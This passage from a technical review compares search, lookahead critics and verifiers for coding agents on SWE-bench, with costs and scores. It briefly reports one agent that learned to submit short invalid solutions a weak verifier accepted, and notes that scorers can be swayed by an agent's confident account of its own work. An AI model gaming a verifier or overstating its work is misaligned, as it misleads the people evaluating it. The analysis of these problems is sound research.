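Coverage was therefore the tighter limit. GPT-4o produced no correct patch for two thirds of the tasks, even with search and a critic to guide it. In the talk, Antoniades and colleagues say this is mainly because models can produce only a limited number of different solutions, even with feedback. They add that models are poor at planning how to allocate a search budget, and conclude that models need training to make better use of extra compute.

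This is more cautious than the original paper, which reported that the number of resolved issues rose steadily with more iterations. Both can be true, since the number can keep rising for a while before it levels off.

Using several models covered more tasks than searching longer with one. The other four models resolved 33 tasks that GPT-4o did not. With GPT-4o's 93, the total is 126 tasks, or 42% of the benchmark, compared with the 34% that GPT-4o covered with up to five patches. Llama was among the weakest models, yet it resolved eight tasks that none of the others did. The 42% is an upper limit that assumes the right model's patch is always chosen, and reaching it would require five separate searches, one per model.

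### The price of five points

Antoniades and colleagues report the costs in an appendix. With GPT-4o, the plain loop cost $40.86 for 300 tasks, or about 14 cents per task. The search cost 14 times as much, $576, or about $1.92 per task. The plain loop resolved 77 tasks, at 53 cents each. The search resolved 16 more for an additional $535, or $33 each.

The extra cost comes partly from exploring more steps. The value agent adds to it by rereading the whole path each time it scores a node, and the debate at the end adds more model calls.

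One search costs as much as 14 runs of the plain loop. If the debate chose correctly 84% of the time, those 14 attempts would have to include a correct patch for about 37% of the tasks to match the search's 31.0%. That is a modest requirement, since a single attempt already produces a correct patch for 25.7%. The debate might choose less accurately among 14 patches than among five, which would raise the required 37%.

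The headline comparison doesn't test this, since the plain agent gets one run and no selector. Another appendix comes closer by reporting the plain agent's pass@5 from five runs on each task. The two methods then produce a similar number of patches, and this is the right comparison for judging whether the tree finds solutions that ordinary reruns miss. The budgets still differ, because five plain runs with GPT-4o would cost about $204. A user would also need the debate, or some other selector, to choose which of the plain agent's five patches to score.

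### The tree, the critique and the selector

The 5-point gain comes from the whole system, and the main results do not show how much each part contributed. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the debate that selects the final patch. Average pass@5 across the five models is 25.5%. If the search had instead submitted the patch with the highest average value, which was correct 73% of the time, the score would have been about 18.6% (73% of 25.5%). The plain loop averaged 17.3%, so the estimated gain without the debate is only 1 to 2 points.

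The estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, and the two selection accuracies may not refer to exactly the same tasks as pass@5. It still gives reason to doubt that the tree alone accounts for most of the improvement. The debate needs only a set of finished patches, so it would work just as well on patches from independent plain runs.

The critique could also be used without the tree search. A plain agent could receive the same comments before submitting and revise its patch in place. A comparison with such an agent would show how much the search gains by restoring an earlier state rather than correcting the current one. Going back may help because a model that continues along the same path has its old mistakes in its context. However, SWE-Search reports that when the agent went back without a critique, it tended to repeat much the same actions, which is at least partly evidence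 against this benefit.

A little of the gain from search may come from the modified baseline agent, which can move freely from planning to other steps. This freedom raised GPT-4o's score without search by 1.4 points, or four tasks. But *SWE-Search* notes that it can also trap an agent in endless loops, which a search can escape by moving to another branch. *SWE-Search* tested the original, stricter agent only with GPT-4o. If the weaker models got stuck more often, some of their gain came from fixing a problem that the modification introduced.

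### Moving beyond fixed steps

The git-like tree works because Moatless gives its agent a small set of tools for finding code, editing it and running tests, so the files make up almost all of the state that the search needs to restore. An agent with a full command line can change much more than the source files, so restoring them is not enough. Zainullina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that MCTS is often unsuitable in such cases because it is difficult to save the intermediate states of a Docker container, the isolated environment in which most coding agents run.

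The value agent also depends on the fixed tools. It has separate instructions for searching, planning and editing. A single shell command can search for a line, change it and run a test, so it fits none of these categories. Applying the method to a different scaffold would require new categories and new instructions. SWE-Replay, a later method, is designed to work without a value agent.

Örwall's own toolkit later scored much higher, apparently without tree search. Ecosyste.ms' *Moatless Tools*, a copy of the project's page from April 2025, lists 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, at 2.7 resolved tasks per dollar, and 30.7% for DeepSeek-V3, at 24 per dollar. The page doesn't name the benchmark set for the second result, but it is probably also Lite, because 30.7% corresponds to 92 of 300 tasks and none of the toolkit's other sets can produce that percentage. Both runs had a limit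 of 20 iterations, and the sample code on the page uses a plain loop.

DeepSeek-V3 resolved its 92 tasks for about $4, or 24 tasks per dollar. GPT-4o with SWE-Search had resolved 93 for $576. The toolkit had changed in the meantime, and DeepSeek charged far less than OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence about search as a method. But anyone spending money on coding agents in early 2025 would have gained much more from changing the model than from adding tree search.

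The current version of Örwall's *Moatless Tools* lists 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, at 63 cents per task. It again doesn't name the benchmark set, but if Örwall used one of the sets that the toolkit offers, the result must be from SWE-bench Verified. Solving 354 of Verified's 500 tasks gives exactly 70.8%, while the closest possible scores on Lite's 300 tasks are 70.7% and 71.0%. Because the tasks differ, the result can't be compared directly with the 31.0% on Lite.

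The run almost certainly used a plain loop. The toolkit offers four ways to run an agent on SWE-bench, two based on function calling (in which the model requests a tool in a structured format) and two based on ReAct. The page refers readers to a separate repository for the paper's implementation of SWE-Search.

Other developers got similar results with the same generation of models. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* concludes that most agents built on Claude 4, including Bloop's own, did not beat the baseline Anthropic had published for the model. Some of those agents used elaborate tools and combined several attempts.

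## One-step lookahead with a trained critic

SWE-Search restores only files, which is not enough when an agent has a full command line. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina and colleagues use the SWE-agent scaffold to test what such an agent can do when it cannot return to an earlier state. They train a second model, the critic, to judge actions before the agent executes them and to choose among finished attempts. When the critic did both, two different agents resolved nearly twice as many tasks, although most of the evidence comes from a set of 50 tasks.

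### Why a running container is hard to copy

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if the scaffold cannot save its state at any moment and restore it later. Such an environment rules out Monte Carlo tree search, because the agent cannot undo an action and the scaffold cannot try different actions from copies of the same state.

A container's running processes are harder to copy than its files. An agent may start a server or a long test in the background, and these programs hold data in memory and exchange messages. A Linux tool called CRIU, which Docker supports, can save running processes to disk and restart them. But Zainullina and colleagues point out that CRIU does not reliably preserve shared memory or the channels between processes. Restored processes may also get new ID numbers and lose their connection to the process that started them.

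The scaffold could instead start a fresh container and repeat every action up to the desired point. This is slow if the actions include compiling code or running tests. It may also produce a different state, because some results depend on the time, the order in which processes run or outside servers. Zainullina and colleagues accept that SWE-Search got useful results by restoring only files, but expect that approach to fail on problems such as race conditions, which are bugs that depend on timing.

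Faster ways of restoring a state have since weakened this argument. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed several methods, using searches that SWE-Search had run on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Replaying the actions took 14.2 seconds on average, CRIU with copied files took 0.6 seconds, and the sandbox platform E2B took 0.4 seconds. A search of 30 iterations restored a state about 28 times, so replay would add more than six minutes per task. E2B would add about 40 seconds, mostly for saving states. The DeltaBox system stores only what has changed since the last save and restores a state in about 2 milliseconds.

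*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire running container, including its memory and internal network connections, in about a second, but it was tested on chip-design software rather than SWE-bench. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids having to copy running processes by saving the files after every turn and starting a new virtual machine from them. None of these systems can undo a request the agent has already sent to an outside server.

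Tree search in a container is now possible for most coding tasks, but it takes a lot of computing resources. Lookahead still has the advantage of needing no saved states.

### Judging an action before executing it

An action is only text until the scaffold executes it, so an agent can consider several actions without changing anything. One-step lookahead repeats four steps until the attempt ends:

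1. The agent's model reads the history and writes K candidate actions.
2. The critic reads the same history and scores each candidate.
3. The scaffold executes the candidate with the highest score and discards the others.
4. The result goes into the history.

The score is an estimate of the action value, Q(s, a). Here s is the history so far and a is the candidate action. Leaving aside a discount for distant rewards, Q is the probability that the attempt will succeed if the agent takes this action and then continues in a plain loop. The rule for choosing among the candidates a₁ to a_K is

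a* = the candidate a_k with the highest Q(s, a_k).

Suppose the model writes three candidate actions whose true chances of success are 20%, 30% and 50%. A plain agent would execute whichever it wrote first and succeed 33% of the time on average. An agent with a perfect critic would choose the best candidate and succeed 50% of the time. Small improvements also compound over a long attempt. An agent that makes the right decision 80% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, completes ten steps correctly in 11% of attempts. At 90%, it does so in 35% of attempts. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the effect on them is smaller.

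*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) relates this rule to the policy improvement theorem from reinforcement learning. If the values are exact, always taking the action with the highest Q cannot make an agent worse. A trained critic only estimates them, so the guarantee no longer holds. The critic also has a harder task than the model in LATS, which rated each action after seeing the result. It has to score a command such as "run the tests" without knowing whether they will pass.

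The second method, selection, runs N complete attempts and submits the one whose final action the critic scores highest. At that point, the critic only has to predict whether the patch will pass the hidden tests. Other groups train verifiers that score only finished attempts. A single critic that can score any step can be used for both methods together, guiding lookahead within each of the N attempts and then selecting among them.

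Zainullina and colleagues argue that lookahead costs little because most of an agent's cost comes from processing its long history, which is done only once for all K candidates. However, they don't report costs for their own runs, and the critic must process the history too.

### Training the critic

Zainullina and colleagues used a training set of 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python projects, filtered to exclude the SWE-bench test tasks. They ran the open model Qwen2.5-72B on the issues, tested its patches, trained it further on some of the successful attempts, and repeated the process with the improved model. This produced a better agent and a collection of 80,000 successful and failed attempts.

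They trained the critic on this collection, starting from another open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They replaced the part that predicts words with one that outputs a single number at the end of each agent turn. The critic's prompt also names the version of the agent it is judging, since a risky action may work for a strong agent but not for a weak one.

The tests show only whether a whole attempt succeeded, but training the critic requires a target for every step. One option is to label every step with the final outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. These labels are right on average over many attempts, but individual ones can be misleading. An agent may find the right file at step 5 and ruin the patch at step 30, and then the good search is labeled 0. The other option is to use the critic's own estimate at the next step as the target. These targets vary less, but any error in that estimate carries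 over to the step before.

The setting λ in the method TD(λ) controls the mix. A value of 1 uses only the final outcome, and a value of 0 uses only the next estimate. Ignoring the discount, the target for a step before the last is

target(t) = (1 − λ) × Q(t+1) + λ × target(t+1),

where Q(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next action and the target for the last action is the real outcome. The best setting was λ = 0.7. The real outcome then has a weight of 70% one step before the end but only 3% ten steps before it, so the critic learns about early actions mostly from its own estimates of later ones.

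The discount γ reduces the value of a success for each step still to come. With a low γ, the critic gave higher scores to actions likely to finish the attempt quickly, and the agent tended to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests. As γ approached 1, success rates rose and attempts became longer.

The critic's size also mattered. Lookahead raised the Qwen agent's resolve rate from 16.2% to 26.8% with the Llama-70B critic, but to 21.0% with an 8B Llama critic and 20.2% with a 7B Qwen critic. With Qwen2.5-72B as the critic, the rate rose to only 22.8%, but Zainullina and colleagues had tuned the training settings for Llama-70B and reused them for the other critics.

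### Results on 50 tasks

Most of the experiments use Verified-50, a set of 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The training process produced the Qwen-based agent. GPT-4o is the original model, and the critic was not trained on any of its attempts. Lookahead chose among four candidates.

| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
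| Selection among 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection among 10 attempts | 37.6% | not run |
| Lookahead and selection among 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 | 44.1% | not run |

Lookahead alone added 9.6 points for the Qwen-based agent and 7.2 for the GPT-4o agent. For Qwen, it did as well as selecting among five complete attempts. Combining lookahead with selection gave the best results for both agents.

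Zainullina and colleagues also report that five Qwen attempts included a correct patch for 41.8% of the tasks without lookahead and 51.2% with it. When there was a correct patch to choose, the critic chose one 77% of the time without lookahead and 78% with it. Lookahead therefore helped Qwen by producing correct patches for more tasks.

For GPT-4o, coverage rose by only one task, from 46% to 48%, while the selector's accuracy rose from 74% to 83%. The selector may have improved because lookahead made more of the five attempts correct on tasks that GPT-4o could already solve, which would make a correct attempt easier to pick.

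The Qwen-based agent resolved 40.8% of the 500 tasks in Verified by choosing among 8 candidates at each step and then among 15 attempts. This was the highest score at the time for an agent built on an open model. SWE-Gym, an earlier Qwen-based system, had reached 32.0% by choosing among 32 attempts. Zainullina and colleagues do not report the plain loop's score, so the gain over the plain loop on the full set is unknown.

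### How far the doubling holds up

These scores use a rule that Zainullina and colleagues call "until submitted". If an attempt ends before the agent submits a patch, usually because it has run out of context, the scaffold restarts it up to ten times. This rule alone raises the plain Qwen agent from 16.2% to 22.8%, a gain two thirds as large as lookahead's, but leaves GPT-4o unchanged at 22.0%. Every row of the table uses the rule, so its comparisons are fair, but the number of attempts understates the compute used. Qwen needed about 1.65 extra runs per attempt, so selecting among 10 attempts took roughly 26 runs.

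The small number of tasks is a more serious limit. Adding lookahead to selection raises GPT-4o's score from 34% to 40%, a difference of only three tasks, and each score comes from a single group of five attempts. The plain and lookahead scores are averages over ten runs, with a standard error of about 1 point for Qwen and 1.6 for GPT-4o. Those errors include variation between runs on the same 50 tasks but not variation from the choice of tasks, which has a standard error of about 6 points for a score near 30%.

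The reported errors for selection with Qwen are as low as 0.04 points, which is too small for ten independent results. Each score on 50 tasks must be a multiple of 2 points, so ten results averaging 37.6% would have a standard error of at least 0.25 points. The reported errors probably come from drawing many different groups from the same pool of attempts.

The settings may also favour lookahead slightly. Zainullina and colleagues chose λ, the temperature and the number of candidates by comparing success rates, and they do not mention using a separate set of tasks to do so. If they used the same 50 tasks, part of the gain comes from settings that happened to suit those tasks.

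Adding candidates helped only up to K = 8. Zainullina and colleagues attribute this to the critic's inability to distinguish the best candidates beyond that point. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favors those the critic overrates. If every candidate is equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner's score will be too high by about 0.10 on average with four candidates and about 0.14 with eight. Similarly, lookahead in the experiments raised the critic's scores on attempts that went on to fail. Zainullina and colleagues propose repeatedly retraining the critic on such attempts.

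The advantage of lookahead also shrank as the number of attempts grew. For Qwen, it fell from 9.6 points with one attempt to 7.7 with selection among 5 and 6.5 with selection among 10. Zainullina and colleagues suggest that plain attempts might find the same solutions given enough computing power, but the evidence for this is thin. The decline amounts to about one and a half tasks, and it disappears without the "until submitted" rule, where the advantage is 10.6, 9.3 and 10.4 points. Without the rule, the gap in coverage also widens, from 12.8 points with 5 attempts to 16 with 15.

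### SWE-TRACE and guidance from a rubric

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, applied the idea to much stronger agents. They first trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 60,000 synthetic bugs. One model writes a rubric for the issue, which may include the files to change, the kind of change needed and a reasonable number of steps. The critic then scores each candidate action by how well the attempt would fit the rubric if the agent took that action, rather than giving only an estimate of success.

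The agent can choose at random, favoring higher-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to its original probability times e^(βu), where u is the critic's score and β sets how strongly the score counts. If two actions have equal original probabilities and score 0.8 and 0.4, a β of 5 gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance.

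Han and colleagues compared this method on SWE-bench Verified with a plain loop and with several complete attempts run in parallel:

| Model and method | Resolve rate | Minutes per task | Environment executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, plain loop | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, parallel attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, guided actions | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, plain loop | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
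| 30B, parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, guided actions | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Guidance added 7.7 points for the 30B model, well beyond what chance would explain on 500 tasks, and took 1.6 times as long as the plain loop. The 4B model gained only 1.8 points, which could be chance, and took 1.7 times as long. Guidance beat parallel attempts by at most 1.3 points for both models, so its main advantage over them is speed.

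Two details make the result harder to interpret. The number of executions nearly doubled, but an agent that executes one action per step should need more executions only if its attempts become longer. Han and colleagues also describe a version that keeps several actions at each step, but they do not say which version produced these scores.

More importantly, in the method's equations, the model that writes the rubric receives the task's test suite as well as the issue and the code. Han and colleagues write that this model works without knowing the answer, but they do not explain whether the suite includes the hidden tests. If it does, the rubric could reveal what the grading program checks, and the 7.7 points would overstate how much guidance can help a real user.

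### SWE-VERIFIER and the cost of checking every step

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) tested lookahead on two models that already resolve about three quarters of Verified in a plain loop. Scoring three candidates at every step barely improved their results. When each model judged its own candidates, MiniMax-M2.7 went from 75.5% to 75.3% at 3.35 times the cost of the plain loop, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 72.6% to 72.7% at 3.99 times the cost.

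Suppose that reading makes up 80% of the cost of a plain attempt and writing 20%, and that rereading a stored history costs a fifth of the normal price. Under their cost formula, with three candidates at every step, the agent's reading costs 1.12 times as much as a whole plain attempt and its writing 0.60 times as much. If the verifier is as expensive as the agent's own model, it adds 0.80 for reading the history and 0.40 for writing its assessments, which brings the total to 2.92 times the cost of a plain attempt. A critic that outputs only a number, like the one Zainullina and colleagues trained, would save most of the 0.40 but not the 0.80.

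Better decisions can shorten attempts and recover some of this cost. In the example, attempts would have to become 66% shorter to break even, but the largest reduction Zou and colleagues observed was 19%.

SWE-VERIFIER therefore scores only the first candidate at most steps. If the score is high enough, the agent executes that candidate. Otherwise, it writes two more and executes the highest-scoring of the three. The verifier is a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. To train it, Zou and colleagues took 6,000 steps from successful attempts by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, collected alternative actions from weaker and stronger models, and executed those actions. GPT-5.6 then graded the actions based on the results. They trained the verifier to predict these grades, so it did not have to learn which steps were good from the final outcome of each attempt.

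| Agent's model | Plain loop | With SWE-VERIFIER | Gain in points | Cost relative to plain loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 77.2% | 1.7 | 1.09 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 | 1.13 times |

The agent compared candidates at fewer than 4% of steps, or about 1.6 times per attempt. The cost figures exclude the small verifier, which scores an action at every step, so the true overhead is somewhat higher.

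A gain of 1.7 points could be noise, since the plain MiniMax score is an average of three runs with a reported spread of 1.4 points. All four versions of the verifier improved both models, which makes a real benefit more likely, but these comparisons aren't independent because they use the same tasks and the same plain runs. Zou and colleagues chose the score thresholds for MiniMax on 202 tasks from Verified itself, then used a single threshold for DeepSeek without further tuning, so tuning is less likely to have inflated the DeepSeek result.

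Training the verifier mostly saved money. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B verifier raised MiniMax to 76.9% at 1.20 times the cost of the plain loop. A trained version that writes no rubric reached the same score at 1.05 times the cost. It compared candidates at only 0.45% of steps, which is about once in every five attempts, or roughly 106 times over the whole benchmark. The net gain was about seven tasks, which may mean that the verifier is very good at finding the decisive steps, but may also be luck.

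Comparing candidates at more steps can even lower the score. On the 202 tasks, this trained version scored 72.3% when it compared candidates at 0.47% of steps but 67.2% when it did so at every step, below the plain loop's 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because it had learned from clearly different actions, as they had removed near duplicates from the training data. In a real attempt, all the candidates come from the same model and may differ only slightly.

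Asking the model for more varied candidates did not solve this. When Zou and colleagues, in a separate test, told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse, its resolve rate fell from 75.5% to 70.2%, a larger change than any of the gains. The timing of the model's switch from exploring the code to fixing it also changed, and its attempts became shorter.

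At least one of three plain MiniMax attempts produced a correct patch on 82.2% of the tasks, so perfect selection would have added 6.7 points, about four times as much as SWE-VERIFIER did. But letting MiniMax choose among three finished attempts added only 0.4 points and cost 3.5 times as much as the plain loop.

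## Many independent attempts and a verifier that picks one

The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to run the plain agent loop several times, each on a fresh copy of the code, and have a verifier choose one of the finished patches. This requires no saved intermediate states and no critic to judge each step. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, rises reliably with the number of attempts, k, but picking a correct patch is harder. The better verifiers have achieved roughly half the improvement that perfect selection would bring.

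### Coverage with up to 250 attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made 250 independent attempts at each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, using the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with an unmodified version of Örwall's Moatless Tools. A single attempt resolved 15.9% of the tasks on average, while 250 attempts produced at least one correct patch for 56% of the tasks. At the time, the best published single-attempt system, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 43%.

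The two figures are not directly comparable because the 56% is pass@250 and the 43% is the score of submitted patches. Brown and colleagues treat coverage and success as the same on SWE-bench. That would be reasonable only for a developer who already has complete tests for the fix.

The same caution applies to their cost comparison. Five DeepSeek attempts per task covered 29.6% of Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39. A selector would have to choose correctly on 90% of the tasks for which DeepSeek produced a correct patch to match Claude's score.

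At DeepSeek's price of 0.72 cents per attempt, 250 attempts at each of the 300 tasks would cost about $540. SWE-Search spent $576 on its tree search with GPT-4o, and its final patches covered 34% of the same benchmark. Independent attempts by a weaker but much cheaper model therefore covered far more tasks for about the same money, but a verifier would have to choose from 250 patches per task instead of five.

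Unreliable tests are a particular risk when an agent makes so many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass by luck and count as a success. Brown and colleagues found 34 tasks in Lite whose tests gave inconsistent results on the same patch. In 30 of these, even the maintainers' own fix sometimes failed. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for the 34 tasks 11 times and took the majority result. Coverage followed much the same curve when they left these tasks out.

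### A scaling law for coverage

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes many of their coverage curves:

log(c) ≈ a × k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a × k^b).

Here c is the coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Both constants are negative when coverage rises with k.

The two ends of the SWE-bench Lite curve are enough for a rough fit. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a is the logarithm of 0.159, or −1.84. For coverage to reach 56% at k = 250, b has to be about −0.21. The fitted curve gives 27% for five attempts, fairly close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. It also implies that each doubling of k adds about 5 points over the whole range, so going from 125 attempts per task to 250 adds about as much coverage as going from one to two.

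Coverage grows this slowly because tasks differ so much in difficulty. If every task had the same 15.9% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would cover 58% of them, about twice the measured figure. But DeepSeek solves some tasks almost every time, so extra attempts at those don't raise coverage. Further gains come from tasks that it solves only once in dozens or hundreds of attempts.

The formula is unreliable far beyond the measured range. It approaches 100% as k grows, but no number of honest attempts will pass a broken test. It also fit some of the curves poorly, including one for Llama-3-8B on formal mathematics. Sampling also cannot replace missing skills. The Pythia models, which were trained on little code, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems even with 10,000 samples per problem.

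Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k and found that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves on mathematics and programming problems. If a small model needs ten times as many samples to go from 20% to 40% coverage, a larger model in its family also needs about ten times as many, but it reaches 20% with fewer samples.

### CodeMonkeys has to submit one patch

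Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, took up the problem that the earlier paper had left open. Their system makes ten attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and submits one result:

1. A cheaper model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reads every Python file in the project outside the test folders and marks the relevant ones. All ten attempts share this list.
2. In each attempt, Claude writes a script that reproduces the issue, runs it on the original code and corrects it, for up to eight rounds.
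3. Claude writes an edit, runs the script with and without it, and revises both, again for up to eight rounds.
4. The scaffold runs all ten scripts on all ten edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most scripts.
5. Claude writes further tests to tell those three edits apart, reads the results and picks one.

At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the tasks, and the system resolved 57.4%. Running the system cost $2,292, or $4.58 per task. Choosing among the edits accounted for less than 6% of the total.

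Ehrlich and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of attempts. After the first few of each, settings with similar costs had similar coverage, whether the money went into longer attempts or more of them. However, raising the limit on rounds doesn't help an attempt in which Claude has already approved a wrong edit. A new attempt may avoid the mistake, but it also gives the selector another patch to reject.

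### What the selector recovered and what it lost

Choosing one of the ten edits at random would have resolved 45.8% of the tasks on average. This equals best@1, the score of a single attempt. The distance from there to the 69.8% coverage is 24.0 points, or 120 of the 500 tasks. The selector recovered 11.6 points (58 tasks) and lost the other 12.4 (62 tasks). As a share,

(best@k − best@1) / (pass@k − best@1) = (57.4 − 45.8) / (69.8 − 45.8) = 48%.

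This measure is stricter than the selector accuracy used earlier. CodeMonkeys chose correctly on 82% of the tasks that had a correct edit (57.4/69.8), but random choice would have been right on 66% of them, because on many tasks most of the ten edits were correct.

In a second experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues combined the final patches of CodeMonkeys with those of the top four systems on the leaderboard. At least one of the five patches was correct for 80.8% of the tasks. Their selector resolved 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five systems. It again chose a correct patch for 82% of the tasks that had one. But random choice would have resolved 60.9% of all tasks, so the selector closed only 27% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection.

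The same calculation applies to the lookahead experiments. The critic that Zainullina and colleagues trained recovered half the distance for each of their two agents when it chose among five plain attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 recovered 6% of the distance when it chose among three of its own attempts.

Improving results through selection is expensive even when the selection step is cheap. Running CodeMonkeys once on each task, including the initial reading of the project, would have cost roughly $535 for the whole benchmark. The other nine attempts per task and the selection cost about $1,760 more and resolved 58 more tasks, or about $30 for each extra task. With SWE-Search, each extra task cost $33, though with a different model and a different set of tasks.

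### Votes and tests

Among the early systems to pick from many patches was *Agentless* (2024). It replaces the agent's loop with a fixed sequence that finds the code to change, writes candidate patches and validates them. It resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32.0%, at a cost of 70 cents per task. Its selector combines three signals:

- The project's existing tests show which patches break something that used to work. They can't show whether a patch fixes the issue, since an empty patch would pass them all.
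- Reproduction tests, which the model writes from the issue, check for the fix. Like the self-written tests in LATS, they can mislead.
- A majority vote picks the most common patch among those that remain.

Antoniades and colleagues decided against using voting in SWE-Search because correct patches were too rare. Voting also needs a rule for deciding when two patches are the same, because programmers can write one fix in many ways.

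CodeMonkeys did not use the project's existing tests, which Ehrlich and colleagues name as a possible improvement. It compared four ways of choosing among its ten edits, using model-written tests, model judgement or both. Showing Claude all ten edits and asking it to choose did worst, although it still beat random selection. Submitting the edit that passed the most model-written tests did better. Filtering by those tests and then asking Claude to choose among the top three did better again, and letting Claude write more tests at that stage did best.

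### Trained scorers that read the attempt

A trained scorer takes the issue and an attempt, often including every command and its output, and estimates whether the patch is correct. Developers train it on attempts whose outcome they know. In the common version, the scorer answers "yes" or "no", and the scaffold converts the probabilities it assigns to the two words into a score:

score = e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no)),

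where l_yes and l_no are the logarithms of those probabilities. The scaffold submits the attempt with the highest score.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 tasks with working test environments and used them to train an agent and a verifier. Together, the agent and verifier resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 26.0% of Lite. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) list the 32B agent's score without the verifier as 20.6% on Verified, so selection added about 11 points.

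*R2E-Gym* (2025) compares scorers of this kind with verifiers that run tests, then combines the two. Tests can't distinguish between patches that all pass, and a scorer can give too much weight to an agent's confident account of its own work. Choosing among 16 attempts raised the R2E-Gym agent's score from 34.4% to 49.4%.

*SWE-World* also gives results for several later agents, all built on open models with about 32 billion parameters:

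| Agent | k | Best@1 | Best@k | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 16 | 34.4% | 49.4% | 15.0 |
| Skywork-SWE | 8 | 38.0% | 47.0% | 9.0 |
| DeepSWE | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 16.8 |
| SWE-Lego | 16 | 52.6% | 58.8% | 6.2 |

The gains don't show which verifiers are better, because each verifier chose among a different agent's attempts and the list does not include pass@k. A small gain may come from a weak verifier or from attempts that left little room for improvement. *SWE-World* also lists Kimi-Dev, a 72B model, at 48.6% with one attempt and 60.4% with 40. The first score comes from the SWE-agent scaffold and the second from Agentless, so part of the 11.8-point difference may be due to the scaffold rather than selection. Developers of commercial models also publish scores for parallel attempts.

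### A model that predicts the test report

Sun, Song and colleagues replaced the single yes-or-no answer with a simulated test run. Their verifier reasons through the patch's effect, writes a report of which tests would pass, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The scaffold runs the verifier three times on each patch and submits the patch with the highest average verdict.

In a small training experiment, reasoning raised the verifier's share of correct verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%. An agent trained with a verifier that did not reason learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the verifier wrongly accepted.

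The verifier raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts by its developers' own 32B agent. Two older scorers, one from *R2E-Gym* (used without its tests) and one from the agent platform OpenHands, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts.

Unlike the older verifiers, the new one has the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests in its prompt, along with an analysis of the bug that another model wrote after reading both. No real user could run this verifier on an unsolved issue, so the 68.2% is not a best@k score in the usual sense. The verifier can still save computing when developers train agents on old issues with known fixes, which is the main purpose of *SWE-World*.

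A user could expect only the older scorers' gains of 4.4 and 4.6 points, each about twice its standard error by Wang's rule. Even the 55.0% baseline is unusual, since the commands in these attempts never ran. A second model, which also sees the maintainers' fix, predicted their output. Using this model probably did not help the agent much, if at all, since replacing real output with its predictions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's resolve rate from 68.4% to 55.2%.

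Predicting what a large codebase will do is difficult even with the answer at hand, and the verifier makes many mistakes. On a held-out set of attempts, 75.4% of its verdicts were correct, and 22% of the patches it passed would have failed the real tests.

### Rubrics written for each task

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that has no access to the hidden tests or the maintainers' fix. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the codebase for up to 30 turns and writes a checklist for the issue. Its four parts cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the code (for example, no weakened tests) and the expected behaviour when the code runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3.

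GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met for every candidate patch, without running any code. The patch's score is

S = (total weight of the items it meets) / (total weight of all items).

A short rubric for the `kernS` crash might have four items: the function assigns `kern` before using it (weight 3), the reported input no longer crashes (3), existing tests remain unchanged (2) and the edit stays within the function (2). A patch that meets all but the last item would score 8/10. Real rubrics have 13 to 26 items.

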